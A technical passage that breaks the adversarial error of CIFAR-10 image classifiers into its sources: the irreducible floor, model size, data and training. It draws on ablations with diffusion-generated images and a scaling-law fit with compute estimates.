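Let F be the set of classifiers that a network architecture can represent, and let f_n be one with the lowest adversarial risk on the n training images. We can then write the risk of a trained network f as

R(f) = R* + [inf_F R − R*] + [R(f_n) − inf_F R] + [R(f) − R(f_n)],

where all risks are for the true distribution at the same budget. The terms are the true floor, the cost of too small or unsuitable a model, the cost of too little data and the cost of poor training. The last two are hard to separate. Many networks can fit the training images equally well and differ greatly on new ones, so the division depends on which of them we call f_n.

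The best network's measured total adversarial error at 8/255 is about 25 percent, and the minimum on the true distribution is known only to be at most about that. The error of Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network can be partly divided by cause. Of its 56 percent error on test images, about 7 points correspond to errors on training images, which must come from training or model size because the minimum on the sample is zero. The other 50 or so points appear only on new images and could come from any of the four causes.

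More recent experiments change one thing at a time. In the table, Wu et al. and Huang et al. use the same basic network, and the generated images come from a diffusion model.

| Change | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Share of generated images in training raised from 0 to 90 percent | 56.9% → 73.8% (weaker attack) | Wu and colleagues |
| Network about three times as large | 71.3% → 72.2% | Wu and colleagues |
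| Training three times as long | 71.3% → 72.5% | Wu and colleagues |
| Network also learns to match the diffusion model's internal features | 71.3% → 72.0% | Huang and colleagues |
| Larger network and training five times as long | 71.3% → 75.0% | Wu and colleagues |

The diffusion model was trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so the images it generates contain no new information about the true distribution. The 17-point gain from adding them therefore shows that ordinary adversarial training doesn't make full use of the images it has, which explains at least part of what looks like a shortage of data.

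Bartoldson and colleagues come closest to dividing the error. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images and fitted the loss on attacked test images with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. The first term shrinks as networks grow and the second as the dataset grows, while E remains however large both become. Their predicted plateau near 90 percent comes from this fit and assumes perfect generated images. By this estimate, about 16 of the 26 points of error in their best network come from limits on model size and on the amount and quality of data, and about 10 would remain. Reaching that level would take around 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

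The remaining 10 points don't measure the true floor. The true floor can't depend on the training data, but in one version of the fit, E falls from 0.56 to 0.48 when hypothetical perfect images replace those from one of the better image generators. All the networks also came from one family of architectures and one training method, so a different design might have a lower E. We still don't know how much of the 10 points a classifier could avoid.
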